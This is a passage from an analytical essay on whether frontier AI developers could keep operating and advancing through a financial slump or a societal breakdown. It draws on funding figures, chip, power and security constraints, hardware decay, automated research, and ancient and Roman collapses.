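Neither Flight nor Citrini predicts that AI spending will stop. Flight predicts that the economy will cope, while Citrini predicts that it won't but that companies will keep buying AI anyway. Both say too little about the possibility that investors will stop funding AI even though customers keep paying for it.

A company can profit in a slump by selling access to its existing models, but developing much better ones usually takes money from outside investors. That money goes largely to chips, buildings and training runs that may earn money years later.

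Axios reported in September 2026, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was approaching $70 billion. Reuters reported, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Together that is roughly $135 billion a year. Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, put the four companies' planned capital spending for the year at more than five times that amount, and 77 per cent above the year before. The comparison is rough, because the four also build data centres for advertising and ordinary cloud services, but it still shows that the industry is building far more for future customers than for present ones.

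Citrini's scenario has data-centre spending of $150–200 billion a quarter, or $600–800 billion a year, which is about what the four companies planned for 2026. Spending in the scenario has therefore more or less stopped growing by 2028. Wachter and Wachter quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as expecting infrastructure spending to reach "multiple trillions a year by 2028 or 2029". Developers in Citrini's scenario would have far less computing power than Amodei expects, but they would still have plenty.

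A leading AI developer can depend heavily on investors. The Information reported in September 2025 that OpenAI expected its spending through 2029 to exceed its income by about $115 billion. In February 2026 it reported that OpenAI had raised its forecast of this shortfall through 2030 by $111 billion. Revenue has grown very quickly since then, so both forecasts may be out of date. But in September 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion more from investors, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

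A moderate fall in share prices would make this money more expensive without cutting it off. At a valuation of $1.4 trillion, OpenAI could raise $30 billion by selling about 2 per cent of the company. If its value fell by 38 per cent, as share prices do in Citrini's scenario, it would have to sell about 3.5 per cent. Its existing owners would dislike that, but they could afford it. The greater danger is a panic in which investors won't buy at any reasonable price.

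Citrini's scenario includes such a panic but largely leaves out its effect on AI. The crash begins in private credit, meaning loans from investment funds instead of banks, and some of the same funds finance data centres. Blue Owl, one of the lenders to a failed software company in the scenario, has in reality helped Meta pay for a huge data centre in Louisiana. If these lenders took heavy losses on software, they would be unlikely to go on financing data centres as before.

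Investment could also fall because people came to expect less from AI. Wachter and Wachter try to infer how much growth companies expect from AI by looking at how much they invest. If spending depends heavily on expectations, one disappointing year could reduce it sharply, even if AI had put nobody out of work. In *AI briefing*, for the Economic Policy Institute, Bivens calls AI spending strong but "probably pretty fragile". He also argues that high share prices have supported the American economy more than AI construction has, because people spend more when their investments are worth more. A crash in AI shares could therefore help cause a recession that reduced AI companies' sales.

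A developer short of money would probably keep running its existing models, because they bring in money immediately, and postpone the next large training run. People would keep using AI at work, perhaps more than before, while frontier progress slowed.

Governments could ease or worsen the funding shortage. In Citrini's scenario, American politicians consider paying for household support by taxing the computing that AI uses or by giving the public a share of AI's returns. Either would leave developers with less money for training. But a government that paid benefits out of AI income would have a strong reason to keep the industry running.

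### Whether richer companies would take over

If a developer went bankrupt, another company could buy its useful models and data centres and hire its employees. Microsoft already owns a large stake in OpenAI. Alphabet and Meta train their own advanced models and can pay for much of the work with money from their other businesses. Frontier development could therefore survive the failure of OpenAI, Anthropic or both.

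Competition authorities would be unlikely to block a rescue in the middle of a crisis. In 2008 the British government overrode competition concerns so that Lloyds TSB could take over HBOS, a failing bank. Officials might do the same for a failing AI company if they feared losing an important technology to another country.

A merger of AI developers might slow progress less than it reduced spending. Rival developers train similar models separately, while a single owner could use their combined chips for one larger training run. But the owner would have less reason to hurry, because much of the present spending comes from each company's fear of falling behind the others.

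This argument is weaker because rich companies could be in trouble at the same time. Alphabet and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, and Amazon's shops need customers with incomes. In Citrini's scenario, advertisers would also have little reason to pay to reach even people who still had incomes, because AI agents would do their shopping and ignore brands and familiar apps. The companies best able to rescue a failed developer would then be cutting their own data-centre plans.

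But even if the four companies cut their planned spending of $725 billion by half, they would spend only about a tenth less than the roughly $410 billion they spent in 2025. Some of that would go to maintaining existing services, but enough would probably remain for at least one or two companies to keep training frontier models. Takeovers therefore look like good protection against the failure of one developer, but weaker protection against a general slump, in which they would preserve a smaller industry.

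### Research in earlier slumps

The Great Depression is the best evidence that technology can advance through an economic disaster. The economic historian Alexander Field (2003) called the 1930s *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century*. He measured total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra workers and equipment do not explain. He found that it grew by 2.31 per cent a year in the American economy outside farming and government between 1929 and 1941, compared with 2.02 per cent between 1919 and 1929.

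American manufacturers also expanded their research staff, from 6,274 in 1927 to 10,918 in 1933 and 27,777 in 1940, according to counts Field cites. DuPont's chemists first made nylon in 1935, when unemployment was still extremely high. The figures omit the years between 1927 and 1933, so they don't show how many researchers companies dismissed in the worst years of the slump.

Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2019), in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, recalculated productivity with better data on industries and workers' skills, and rejected Field's claim that the 1930s had the century's fastest productivity growth. Productivity is a poor measure of frontier progress, because it also rises when companies adopt existing technology, such as lorries and better roads. The number of research staff is more relevant here, and it grew more than fourfold between 1927 and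 1940.

Studies of ordinary recessions suggest the opposite. Gadi Barlevy found in *On the Cyclicality of Research and Development* (2007) that American companies tend to spend less on research in recessions. This is puzzling at first, because research should cost a company less in a recession, when it loses few sales by moving its engineers off production.

Access to money explains much of the difference. *Credit constraints and the cyclicality of R&D investment* (Philippe Aghion and colleagues, 2012) studied about 13,000 French companies between 1993 and 2004. Companies that could borrow easily gave research a larger share of their investment in bad times. Those that struggled to borrow gave it a smaller share, cutting research heavily in recessions and not fully restoring it afterwards. Inflation can also hurt research by destroying the value of budgets, as it did in Weimar Germany, but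 prices fall in Citrini's scenario.

In *Did bank distress stifle innovation during the Great Depression?*, Ramana Nanda and Tom Nicholas (2014) found that companies produced fewer and less important patents where local banks were in trouble, especially in industries that needed a lot of capital. American research as a whole held up partly because many research companies were in places with healthier banks or in industries that needed less capital.

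The 1930s are a less comforting precedent for AI because a frontier developer needs many billions of dollars' worth of chips, whereas a chemical company could keep a laboratory going by paying a few dozen scientists and buying modest equipment. Alphabet resembles the large, profitable manufacturers that kept hiring researchers through the Depression. OpenAI looks more like the companies that suffered when lenders failed, although its revenue gives it some protection.

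The dot-com bust is a closer comparison, because investors had also spent heavily on a new technology before most of the revenue arrived. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell by about 78 per cent between March 2000 and October 2002. *Financing Innovation and Growth* (Brown, Fazzari and Petersen, 2009) found that young high-tech companies' research spending depended heavily on their cash flow and on selling new shares, while mature companies' spending did not. Changes in the supply of this funding could explain most of the American research boom of the 1990s. A similar bust in AI would hurt independent developers much more than their established competitors.

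The internet kept improving after the dot-com boom ended in 2000, and later companies benefited from what bankrupt ones had built. LPL Financial's *Imagining the Unthinkable for AI Investors* points out that fibre-optic cable laid during the boom helped create the modern internet, although its investors got poor returns. AI investors could similarly leave behind buildings and power connections. Their chips would be less useful, because companies expect to replace chips after about five or six years, while cable can last for decades. After a long slump, the surviving companies would therefore have plenty of data-centre space but urgently need new chips.

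## Whether AI developers could supply their own chips, power, security and staff

The argument for continued development assumes that private suppliers could provide everything a developer needs while governments fail. Even a developer that still has money after a long slump can buy new chips only if somebody is still making them. Whether suppliers could meet a developer's needs depends partly on whether it wants to run an existing model or build a better one. Running an existing model takes chips, electricity and a fairly small operating staff. Improving on it also takes researchers, experiments and, so far, many more chips every year.

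### Chips

The leading AI developers do not manufacture their own chips. Google and Amazon design some of theirs but pay other companies to make them. For most steps in the chip supply chain, one to three companies do most of the work.

| Step | Who does most of it | If that supply stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens | Factories could keep making existing designs |
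| Lithography machines | ASML in the Netherlands, with optics from Zeiss in Germany | Existing machines would run until their parts wore out |
| Silicon wafers and light-sensitive chemicals | Mainly Japanese companies | Production would stop when stocks ran out |
| Fabrication | TSMC, mostly in Taiwan | No other company could soon match its volume |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, Micron in the United States | Manufacturers could not finish their AI processors |

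Lithography, which uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon discs, is the tightest bottleneck in the chip supply chain. Only ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines can print features smaller than 7 nanometres, according to Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat*. Both TSMC and memory makers need these machines, and in March 2026 the memory maker SK Hynix placed a record $7.9 billion order for them. A failure at ASML would therefore hurt both processor and memory production.

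A developer could try to build its own chip supply chain using older machines. China has attempted something similar with a huge industrial workforce and years of government money, but its chipmakers have relied heavily on imported lithography equipment. A single company in a failing country would have far fewer workers and much less money.

In 2026, the Iran war cut off about 30 per cent of the world's helium, which chip factories use to cool wafers and find leaks in vacuum chambers. Iranian strikes damaged Qatar's main gas complex, and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz blocked its exports. Taiwan was especially exposed. Its chipmakers had bought nearly 88 per cent of their rare-gas imports from Qatar in 2025, up from 46 per cent four years earlier, as Hsiao (2026) reported in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*.

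The effects appeared within weeks. The American supplier Airgas told one customer to expect at most half of its normal helium, and short-term prices more than doubled, according to Hindustan Times' *Iran War Chokes Off Helium Supply Critical for AI*. Reuters' *Helium Shortage Has Started Impacting Tech Supply Chains, Execs Say* (2026) quotes a sales manager at VAT, a Swiss maker of semiconductor components, as saying in late March that the shortage was already affecting production at his company and others.

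But the chip industry coped. In November, the chemist Sophia Hayes told Marketplace that she had not heard of any company shutting its plants (*Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?*, 2026). SK Hynix had said early in the war that it had enough helium in stock. Chipmakers could also outbid almost any other user (Small, *A Helium Shortage Is About to Hit the Chip Industry*, 2026). Asian chipmakers turned to American helium. Wang warned that this made them dependent on another single country (*Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk*, 2026).

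The episode is good evidence that the chain can survive the loss of a large part of one material for eight months. However, chipmakers coped by drawing on stocks, paying high prices and shipping helium through working ports from a second country. Few of these options would exist in a worldwide breakdown. Qatar also said that some of the damage could take up to five years to repair, even though it still had a government, money and foreign engineers. A developer couldn't easily prepare by stockpiling liquid helium, because it slowly boils away. The United States used to keep a national reserve, but sold it in 2024.

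### Power

Data centres usually have diesel generators for power cuts, with enough fuel for a day or two. Running on diesel for longer is impractical at the scale of frontier AI. A site that uses one gigawatt would burn about 6 million litres a day, assuming that its generators turn 40 per cent of the fuel's energy into electricity. That is roughly 170 tanker lorries' worth, and a three-month supply would fill more than one and a half supertankers.

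Natural gas is more practical because it arrives by pipe. Some developers already generate power beside their data centres with gas turbines, which frees them from the public grid but not from the gas network. A one-gigawatt site needs about 5 million cubic metres of gas a day, and people have to keep the wells, processing plants and compressor stations working. Parts of a turbine's hottest section also typically need replacing after about three years of continuous running. Three companies (GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi) make most large turbines, but a developer could store spare parts much more easily than gas.

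Nuclear reactors run for 18 to 24 months between refuellings, and their fuel is compact enough that a site could store several years' supply. But the reactors need specialist operators at all times, and a mistake could make the site uninhabitable.

Solar panels are probably the best power source for a developer that must operate alone for a long time, since they need no fuel and can last 25 years or more. To supply one gigawatt day and night, a sunny site would need about four gigawatts of panels and enough batteries to last until morning. The batteries would wear out first, perhaps after 10 to 15 years. The developer could still train models after that, though more slowly, by running only during the day, saving the half-trained model each evening and continuing the next morning.

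### Security

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute called this the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Amazon divides each region into separate zones so that if one fails, the others can take over, but the drones disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates. Banks, payment companies and a ride-hailing service had outages.

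Amazon protects its data centres with guards, fences and cameras, which keep out intruders but cannot stop missiles, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). In September, Amazon said it could not restart several of the sites Iran had struck, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026). Some customers permanently lost data, as Markovic (2026) reported in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*. The Emirates then considered building data centres underground (Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*).

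Both countries had working governments and armed forces at the time, so a private developer in a failed state would be at much greater risk from anyone with drones. Amazon survived because it has data centres in 39 regions and could tell customers to move to another, which a protected enclave with one large site could not do. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had chosen the Bahrain site because it hosted American military work, which suggests that a developer protected by an army might become a target for that army's enemies.

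Thieves and rioters are easier to keep out. One guard post takes about five people to staff around the clock, allowing for leave and illness, so a site with 20 posts needs roughly 100 guards. That is a small expense for a company with billions of dollars of chips. But without courts or police, the developer would need another way to keep the guards loyal. The guards would also have to protect infrastructure outside the site, such as the gas pipeline, road and fibre-optic cable, which may run for hundreds of kilometres. Staff would need safe homes, food, doctors and schools, or they would leave to look after their families.

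Without police, hackers would have little fear of arrest, and a developer could no longer count on other companies to fix flaws in the software it uses. The developer could disconnect its training computers from the internet, as OpenAI did in October 2026, and still train models on stored data. But if it disconnected all of its computers, it could not sell access to its models and would need another way to pay its guards.

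### How long the hardware would last

Computer chips fail and a cut-off developer could not replace them. Suppose that 9 per cent of the remaining chips fail permanently each year. After t years, the fraction still working is 0.91 to the power of t, which is 62 per cent after five years. The 9 per cent is only an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Chips failing each year | Left after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
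|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 86% | 74% | 54% |
| 9% | 62% | 39% | 15% |
| 20% | 33% | 11% | 1% |

The real rate of decline would depend on heat, how heavily the chips were used and how well technicians could repair them. Technicians could slow the decline by taking working parts from broken servers. But failures might become more common as the equipment aged, and the lack of a few cooling-system parts could disable thousands of working chips.

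The end of growth in the number of chips would matter far more than losing 38 per cent of them in five years. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips is growing 3.3-fold a year. At that rate it would be about 390 times larger after five years. Five years of failures at 9 per cent a year would undo less than five months of that growth.

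A developer could therefore keep serving its existing models for years, perhaps to fewer users. It could also train one larger model by giving up other work. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs and the rest to experiments. A developer in that position could do a final run about ten times larger if it stopped experimenting. Computing for leading training runs has grown four- or fivefold a year, so the increase would equal about a year and a half of the usual growth, and the developer could make it only once.

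### Better algorithms on fixed hardware

Better algorithms could make up for some of the missing chips by reducing the computing needed to train a model to a given standard. Between 2019 and 2026, the computing needed to train a model to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, fell by a factor of about 700, or roughly 2.5 times a year.

Estimates for more capable models vary. For pretraining, the first main stage of training, Cunningham and colleagues cite one study with an estimated gain of 3 times a year, and another with estimates of 1.5 times at small scale and 2.5 times at frontier scale. Estimates for the whole training process are 3.5 and 10 times a year. The table combines four of these figures with growing or shrinking hardware.

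| Yearly gain in efficiency | Combined gain if computing grows 4.5 times a year | Combined gain if 9% of chips fail each year | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 6.8 times | 1.4 times | 16% |
| 2.5 times | 11.3 times | 2.3 times | 34% |
| 3 times | 13.5 times | 2.7 times | 39% |
| 10 times | 45 times | 9.1 times | 58% |

The last column compares the logarithms of the gains because scores on a widely used index of AI capabilities have risen by about the same amount each time computing has grown by a given factor. On these figures, progress would continue at about a sixth to three-fifths of its former pace.

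That is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that efficiency would keep improving as fast as before. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that efficiency tripled each year while research effort (staff and experimental computing combined) also roughly tripled. An isolated developer could not keep tripling its staff or its experimental computing.

Holding research effort constant can greatly slow efficiency gains. Suppose that a fixed amount of effort adds a fixed amount of efficiency each year, which fits their estimate. Efficiency that had been tripling every year would instead rise by about 1.1 times its initial level each year, reaching 1 + 5 × 1.1 = 6.5 times that level after five years. Continued tripling would have made it 243 times as high. With only 62 per cent of the chips left, the developer's combined gain from chips and efficiency would be about fourfold in five years, which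 the industry had been achieving in a little over six months.

Better algorithms may also need more chips to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues compare two simple formulas, in which C is a model's capability, A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training computing:

C = A × T

C = min(A, T) × T

In the first, better algorithms always help. In the second, which they offer as an extreme case, better algorithms stop helping once A is larger than T. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it to 1,000 adds nothing more. If chip failures then reduce T to 62, capability can't exceed 62 × 62, or 3,844, however good the algorithms are.

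Cunningham and colleagues say that a study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues conclusively shows that the first formula is wrong for past progress, because algorithms have improved more for large training runs than for small ones. But large runs might have gained more because researchers expected to have more chips every year and looked for methods that would use them. If chips were scarce for a long time, researchers would have a strong reason to look for methods that suited small runs, as university laboratories already do, though nobody knows how much they would find. A developer could roughly estimate this by giving one team a fixed set of chips for a few years and measuring how much its models improved.

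### AI in place of lost researchers

The calculation above holds research effort constant, but AI systems could add to that effort as they improve, and could replace some of the staff who left. Anthropic publishes an R&D Automation Index, and in September 2026 it said that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the figure doesn't mean that the company could lose a quarter of its researchers without slowing down.

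OpenAI said in the same month, in *Research acceleration*, that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that took the system between four and eight hours. Such a system would help a developer that had lost its junior staff more than one that had lost the people who decide what to try next.

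Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress if the supply of people and chips stopped growing. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration, and it is close to what an isolated developer would need. It occurs if the following product is greater than 1:

return to research × extra research effort per point of capability × capability gained from better algorithms

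They estimate the first term at about 1 and the third at about 6.5, so the middle term must be at least 0.15. This means that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI, would have to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive after a period in which the company's models gained 16 points. That is about 9 per cent a point, since 1.09 to the power of 16 is about 4.

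By this estimate, the feedback is too weak to sustain an acceleration, but it would still help. If AI added to research effort at that rate, the five-year efficiency gain in the earlier example would rise from about 6.5 times to about 16 times, before allowing for failed chips. Progress would continue for years but slow steadily.

The estimate is very rough. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, because engineers were judging their own productivity. But they also think each point of capability is becoming more useful for research. OpenAI has reported that the share of its research computing that went to AI coding grew 100-fold in six months. The product could therefore rise above 1, and a developer cut off after that might keep improving its models quickly with the chips it had.

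MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, are more optimistic. They think there is a roughly even chance that AI could drive accelerating progress through software alone, and they see a lot of room for improvement because today's models learn perhaps 100,000 times less efficiently than people do. However, even in their conservative scenario, in which training runs stop growing, they assume that the computing available to run AI systems doubles every year for a decade, so they were not describing a developer with a shrinking number of chips.

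Current AI agents also seem to run out of ideas quickly. When METR gave agents the task of speeding up the training of a small language model, the agents' first improvements cost little, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. Human researchers' results did not level off so quickly. This is only one task, the agents' results came from a single run, and better agents might do much better.

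AI may also speed up some parts of the work but not others. If two stages of training each use half of the computing and AI cuts one of them to almost nothing, the total only halves, and the developer then has to find another way to improve the other stage. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause "growth spurts" that fade. They also think AI could improve much more at tasks with results that are easy to check, such as making code run faster, than at messier work. An isolated developer would need both kinds of ability, because a system that can rewrite its own training code might not be able to tell a technician how to repair a turbine without the right parts.

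### Automated industry in place of lost suppliers

A developer that could automate mining, manufacturing and repair would not need outside suppliers. MacAskill and Moorhouse explain that adding more machines to factories now eventually brings little benefit, because people still have to do some of the work. If AI and skilful robots could do almost all of that work, they could extract materials, make parts, assemble more robots, and build power stations and chip factories. The new factories could then build others. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that output could double every few years or even every few months.

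They think the two main obstacles are teaching robots to move as flexibly as people and making them cheap. They expect better AI to solve the first. On price, they say robots could follow the same path as solar panels, whose price per watt has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976 as manufacturers have made more of them.

This argument is plausible for a growing economy but much weaker for a collapsing one. Robots get cheaper only if somebody buys them in large numbers. MacAskill and Moorhouse also say that people would have to help build the first advanced robots, so the process would start fairly gradually. If the collapse came during that early period, the developer would lose customers and workers it still depended on.

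The robots would also have to make nearly everything they needed. An industrial system that made 99 per cent of its own parts but imported its chips would stop when the chips ran out. The missing item could also be one that had seemed minor, such as helium. A developer could store some items for years, so the system would not need to make everything at first, but it would have to be able to make each stored item before the stock ran out.

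Factories already use several million industrial robots, mostly for repetitive jobs such as welding and carrying parts, in spaces arranged to suit them. Chip factories are among the most automated, with machines carrying wafers from one tool to the next. But human technicians still do most of the maintenance in chip factories and data centres, because faults vary and can be hard to reach. In early 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots in unfamiliar settings to that of "an extremely drunk person", but noted that they were improving rapidly. Companies have since been trying humanoid robots in factories and warehouses, mainly for simple handling jobs.

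Unlike Hammond's engineers, a developer with only the robots of 2026 would still need electricians, plumbers, machinists and lorry drivers, and could not replace them by training a better language model.

### What a developer could sustain for months, years and decades

If only its own country failed, the developer could continue for as long as it could pay for imports and protect the route to a port. It would be much more constrained if the breakdown affected most of the world.

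A well-prepared developer could keep doing frontier research for some months, since it would have its chips, its staff and a store of spare parts. It might even finish a training run already under way. Electricity would be the most urgent problem. A site that depended on piped gas could shut down the day the gas stopped, while one with its own reactor or solar panels could continue.

Over several years, the developer could probably keep running its models and improve them somewhat. It would gain most from work that needed many ideas and little computing. I expect that losing staff would hurt it before losing chips did, because it could still do a lot of useful work with 62 per cent of its chips, but losing one team of power engineers could close the site.

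A developer would need new chips to keep making frontier progress for decades, but might not need them just to keep running a model. It could run the model on a tenth of its chips and store the rest as spares, which would last for 100 years if 9 per cent of the working chips failed each year and the stored ones did not deteriorate. Pumps, batteries and power supplies would fail long before then, but skilled mechanics could repair or improvise many of these. Frontier training uses as many chips as possible at once, so a developer doing it could not keep most of them as spares. Its new chips would have to come from a surviving chip industry elsewhere or from an automated one that it had finished building before the collapse.

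## What happened to technology in ancient and medieval collapses

Bronze smiths, potters and builders in the ancient world lost their suppliers or customers several times, and archaeologists can often tell what they did next. No ancient society had companies or laboratories that set out to improve technology every year, so we can't learn from these cases what happens when a collapse interrupts organised research. They are much better evidence about whether people keep producing things at scale and how long they remember a skill that nobody pays for.

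### The Aegean after about 1200 BCE

In the thirteenth century BCE, palaces at Mycenae, Pylos and other Greek sites collected taxes in goods, issued raw materials to craftsmen and traded with Cyprus, Egypt and the Hittite Empire in what is now Turkey. In *1177 B.C.*, the archaeologist Eric Cline (2021) describes how kingdoms across the region fell within a few decades. He discusses the roles of invasion, revolt, famine, natural disasters and the end of long-distance trade, and archaeologists still disagree about how much each mattered.

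The Greeks lost writing almost completely. Palace scribes had used a script called Linear B, mainly to keep accounts, and a few dozen of them wrote the tablets that survive from Pylos. After the palaces burned, nobody needed the accounts or trained new scribes. Greeks did not write again for about 400 years, and then they adapted the Phoenician alphabet instead of reviving Linear B. The gap may look more complete than it was, because the clay tablets survived only where fire happened to bake them, and writing on wood or leather would have rotted. On Cyprus, where towns still exported copper, people kept writing in a related script.

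Greek farmers, weavers and potters kept most of their skills. Potters still used the wheel, and by about 1000 BCE Athenian potters were drawing concentric circles on their pots with compasses.

Meanwhile, ironworking spread. Smiths in Anatolia had smelted small amounts of iron since shortly after 2000 BCE, when merchants sometimes valued it at 40 times its weight in silver. After 1200 BCE, iron gradually became an ordinary material for tools and weapons.

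One explanation is that the collapse forced smiths to use iron. Bronze is made of copper and tin, and some of the tin may have come from as far away as Central Asia, whereas iron ore is common almost everywhere. In 1971 the archaeologist Anthony Snodgrass argued that broken trade routes had left Greek smiths short of bronze. Pickles and Peltenburg (1998) note that a tin shortage was for some years the most popular explanation. It would explain why smiths adopted a "seemingly inferior substitute for bronze". Iron becomes clearly harder than bronze only when a smith adds carbon and cools it quickly, and few early iron objects show signs of both steps. The title of an Audioboom broadcast about Cline's later book *After 1177 B.C.*, *Iron Was an Unintended Result of Trade Strangulation*, suggests that the idea remains popular.

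The physical evidence is against a severe shortage. If tin had become scarce, smiths would have put less of it in their bronze, but the tin content of bronzes from Greece, Cyprus and the southern Levant did not fall. The Cypriot copper industry seems to have grown during the twelfth century BCE. Supporters of the shortage theory also relied on a tablet from Pylos that appeared to order the collection of temple bronze for weapons. James Muhly, who had once supported the theory, later argued that the tablet refers to "ship" bronze and shows that the metal trade was still active. Brief local shortages could still have happened without leaving a trace.

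A better explanation is that the collapse changed who controlled metal. The small states that replaced the empires could use local iron ore and depend less on foreign trade. At Tell Hammeh in Jordan, smelters of the tenth and ninth centuries BCE made an estimated 50 to 100 kilograms of iron a year. They seem to have worked seasonally, without close supervision by any ruler. A collapse can therefore help a technology spread, but ironworking was already more than 700 years old when the palaces fell, so its success was at first an example of adoption and only later of frontier progress.

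In *After 1177 B.C.* (2024), Cline emphasises how differently neighbouring societies fared. The Hittite Empire disappeared, while Phoenician cities and Cyprus adapted well and expanded their trade. Greece eventually got its alphabet from the Phoenicians.

### The western Roman Empire

Roman industry supplied ordinary people as well as the rich. *The Fall of Rome* (Oxford University Press, 2005), an extract from a book by historian Bryan Ward-Perkins, describes how a peasant in northern Italy could eat from tableware made near Naples, store liquids in a North African jar and sleep under a tiled roof. At La Graufesenque in southern France, giant kilns fired 30,000 pots at a time, according to Times Higher Education's *The end of the world as they knew it*. Pottery is especially good evidence because it doesn't rot, and archaeologists can usually tell from its shape and clay when and where it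 was made.

The western Roman government lost its provinces and their taxes during the fifth century, and the last emperor in Italy lost his throne in 476. Ward-Perkins (2005) argues in *A Return to Prehistory?* that whole industries and trade networks then disappeared. He rejects the view, popular among historians when he wrote, that the Roman world changed gradually and fairly painlessly into a medieval one.

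The damage differed by region. Ward-Perkins says Britain and parts of coastal Spain lost all sophisticated pottery. In northern Italy, potters kept using the wheel but made fewer and fewer shapes, until by the seventh century the standard vessel was a plain round cooking pot. In southern Italy and the Rhineland, potters kept making practical wheel-turned pots and selling them quite widely. North African workshops exported tableware until the late seventh century, though to fewer, richer customers. Ward-Perkins thinks pottery did not again match the Roman combination of quality, quantity and wide distribution until perhaps the fourteenth century.

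Ward-Perkins explains in *Monte Testaccio* that archaeologists have only a sample of what people once used, so nobody can calculate total production. His claim that quantities collapsed therefore relies partly on the experience of excavators, who find huge amounts of Roman pottery but only a few boxes from the centuries that followed. The loss of particular shapes and methods is more certain, because it doesn't depend on knowing the totals.

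Britain suffered most. No new coins arrived after 402, according to Chemistry World. The historian Robin Fleming finds that skills in iron and copper smelting, plank making, quarrying, tanning and commercial butchery largely disappeared in the generations on either side of 400, according to a summary of her book in Boston College's *School Notes* (2021). People also reused what they could from the past. The inhabitants of Cadbury in Somerset dug 200-year-old burial urns out of cemeteries and cooked in them, according to a London Review of Books article on Fleming's earlier work.

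This economy had depended on the Roman state, although the state didn't make most of the goods. The state collected grain and other supplies as taxes and moved them to soldiers and officials, and traders could use the same secure roads and ships. By the late fourth century, a few large potteries supplied much of Britain. When the state stopped collecting taxes and supplying the army, these potteries lost their transport and many of their customers, and few small local workshops remained to take over.

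Ward-Perkins compares southern Britain after Roman rule with the same region before the Romans came, when its people imported wine, struck silver coins and made pottery for regional markets. None of this happened reliably in the fifth and sixth centuries. Southern Britain had fallen below its pre-Roman level because the Romans had replaced older local arrangements as well as adding new ones, and it returned to that level only in about 700.

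### Metal production after Rome

Pots and coins are hard to count year by year, but metal production left a more regular record. Romans smelted lead ore largely for its silver. The furnaces released lead into the air, and the wind carried some of it to Greenland, where snow buried it.

For *Lead pollution recorded in Greenland ice indicates European emissions tracked plagues, wars* (2018), McConnell, Wilson and colleagues melted a 423-metre length of ice core and measured its lead more than 21,000 times. Earlier historians had relied on 18 samples to cover 1,900 years. The team dated the ancient ice to within a year or two by counting its annual layers, and used a model of modern winds to estimate emissions in Europe. Their emissions estimates could be wrong by a factor of two, but the timing of the changes is more reliable.

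Emissions fell when wars began in the Spanish mining regions and rose when the wars ended. During the first two centuries of the Roman Empire, they were nearly four times as high as in the last decades of the Republic. They plunged after 165, when a plague, probably smallpox, killed miners and customers and drove others away from the mines. Production stayed low for more than 500 years. The first major recovery came in about 750, when miners resumed work in France and England.

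Lead output collapsed about three centuries before the last western emperor lost his throne, while the empire still had courts, armies and people who knew how to smelt silver. That timing fits badly with the idea that technology declines because a government falls. The plague may not be the only cause of the drop, since miners had also used up rich deposits without finding major new ones. Whatever the cause, low production doesn't prove that anyone had forgotten the technique.

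Peat bogs give a second record. Lead from different ores contains different proportions of isotopes (varieties of the same element). *Rise and spread of lead-silver metallurgy deciphered from peatland archives* (Delile, Dendievel and colleagues, 2026) compared lead from 19 bogs with a database of about 7,000 ore samples and counted the matches. The average peat sample had about 122 matches in the early Roman period, 63 in the late Roman period and 42 between AD 500 and 1000. The count then rose to 91 in the High Middle Ages and 130 in the Late Middle Ages. These counts are a rough index and can't be converted into tonnes of metal.

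Mostly the same regions supplied the lead throughout, including the Rhineland, southern France and Britain. This suggests that people kept using known deposits on a smaller scale, although each period spans centuries, so long closures might not show up in the data. Delile and colleagues also cite more detailed records showing that lead pollution returned to early Roman levels in about 1200, roughly a thousand years after the plague.

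A third record, from near a Roman town in Yorkshire, partly contradicts the bleak picture of Britain. In *Aldborough and the metals economy of northern England, c. AD 345–1700*, Loveluck, Millett and colleagues (2025) measured metals in a sediment core from an old river channel 500 metres from the town. Lead and iron production continued after Roman rule and rose (Krakowka, *Ore mining continued in post-Roman Aldborough*). Iron pollution increased steeply in the early sixth century, then fell sharply until the early seventh, possibly because of another plague. From the sixth century, arsenic rose and fell with the iron, which is typical of smelting new ore rather than only reheating scrap.

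The core's dates are less certain than those from the ice. Loveluck and colleagues can check the core against written records after 1100, but one inconsistent date widens the margin of error for everything earlier. The title of Antiquity's *Britain's economy did not collapse after the Romans left* (2025) is too strong, since a single town can't represent the whole island. Most of the evidence for collapse comes from the south-east. Northern smiths may have kept working with nearby ore and coal while southern potters lost their customers.

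### The Roman east and medieval farming

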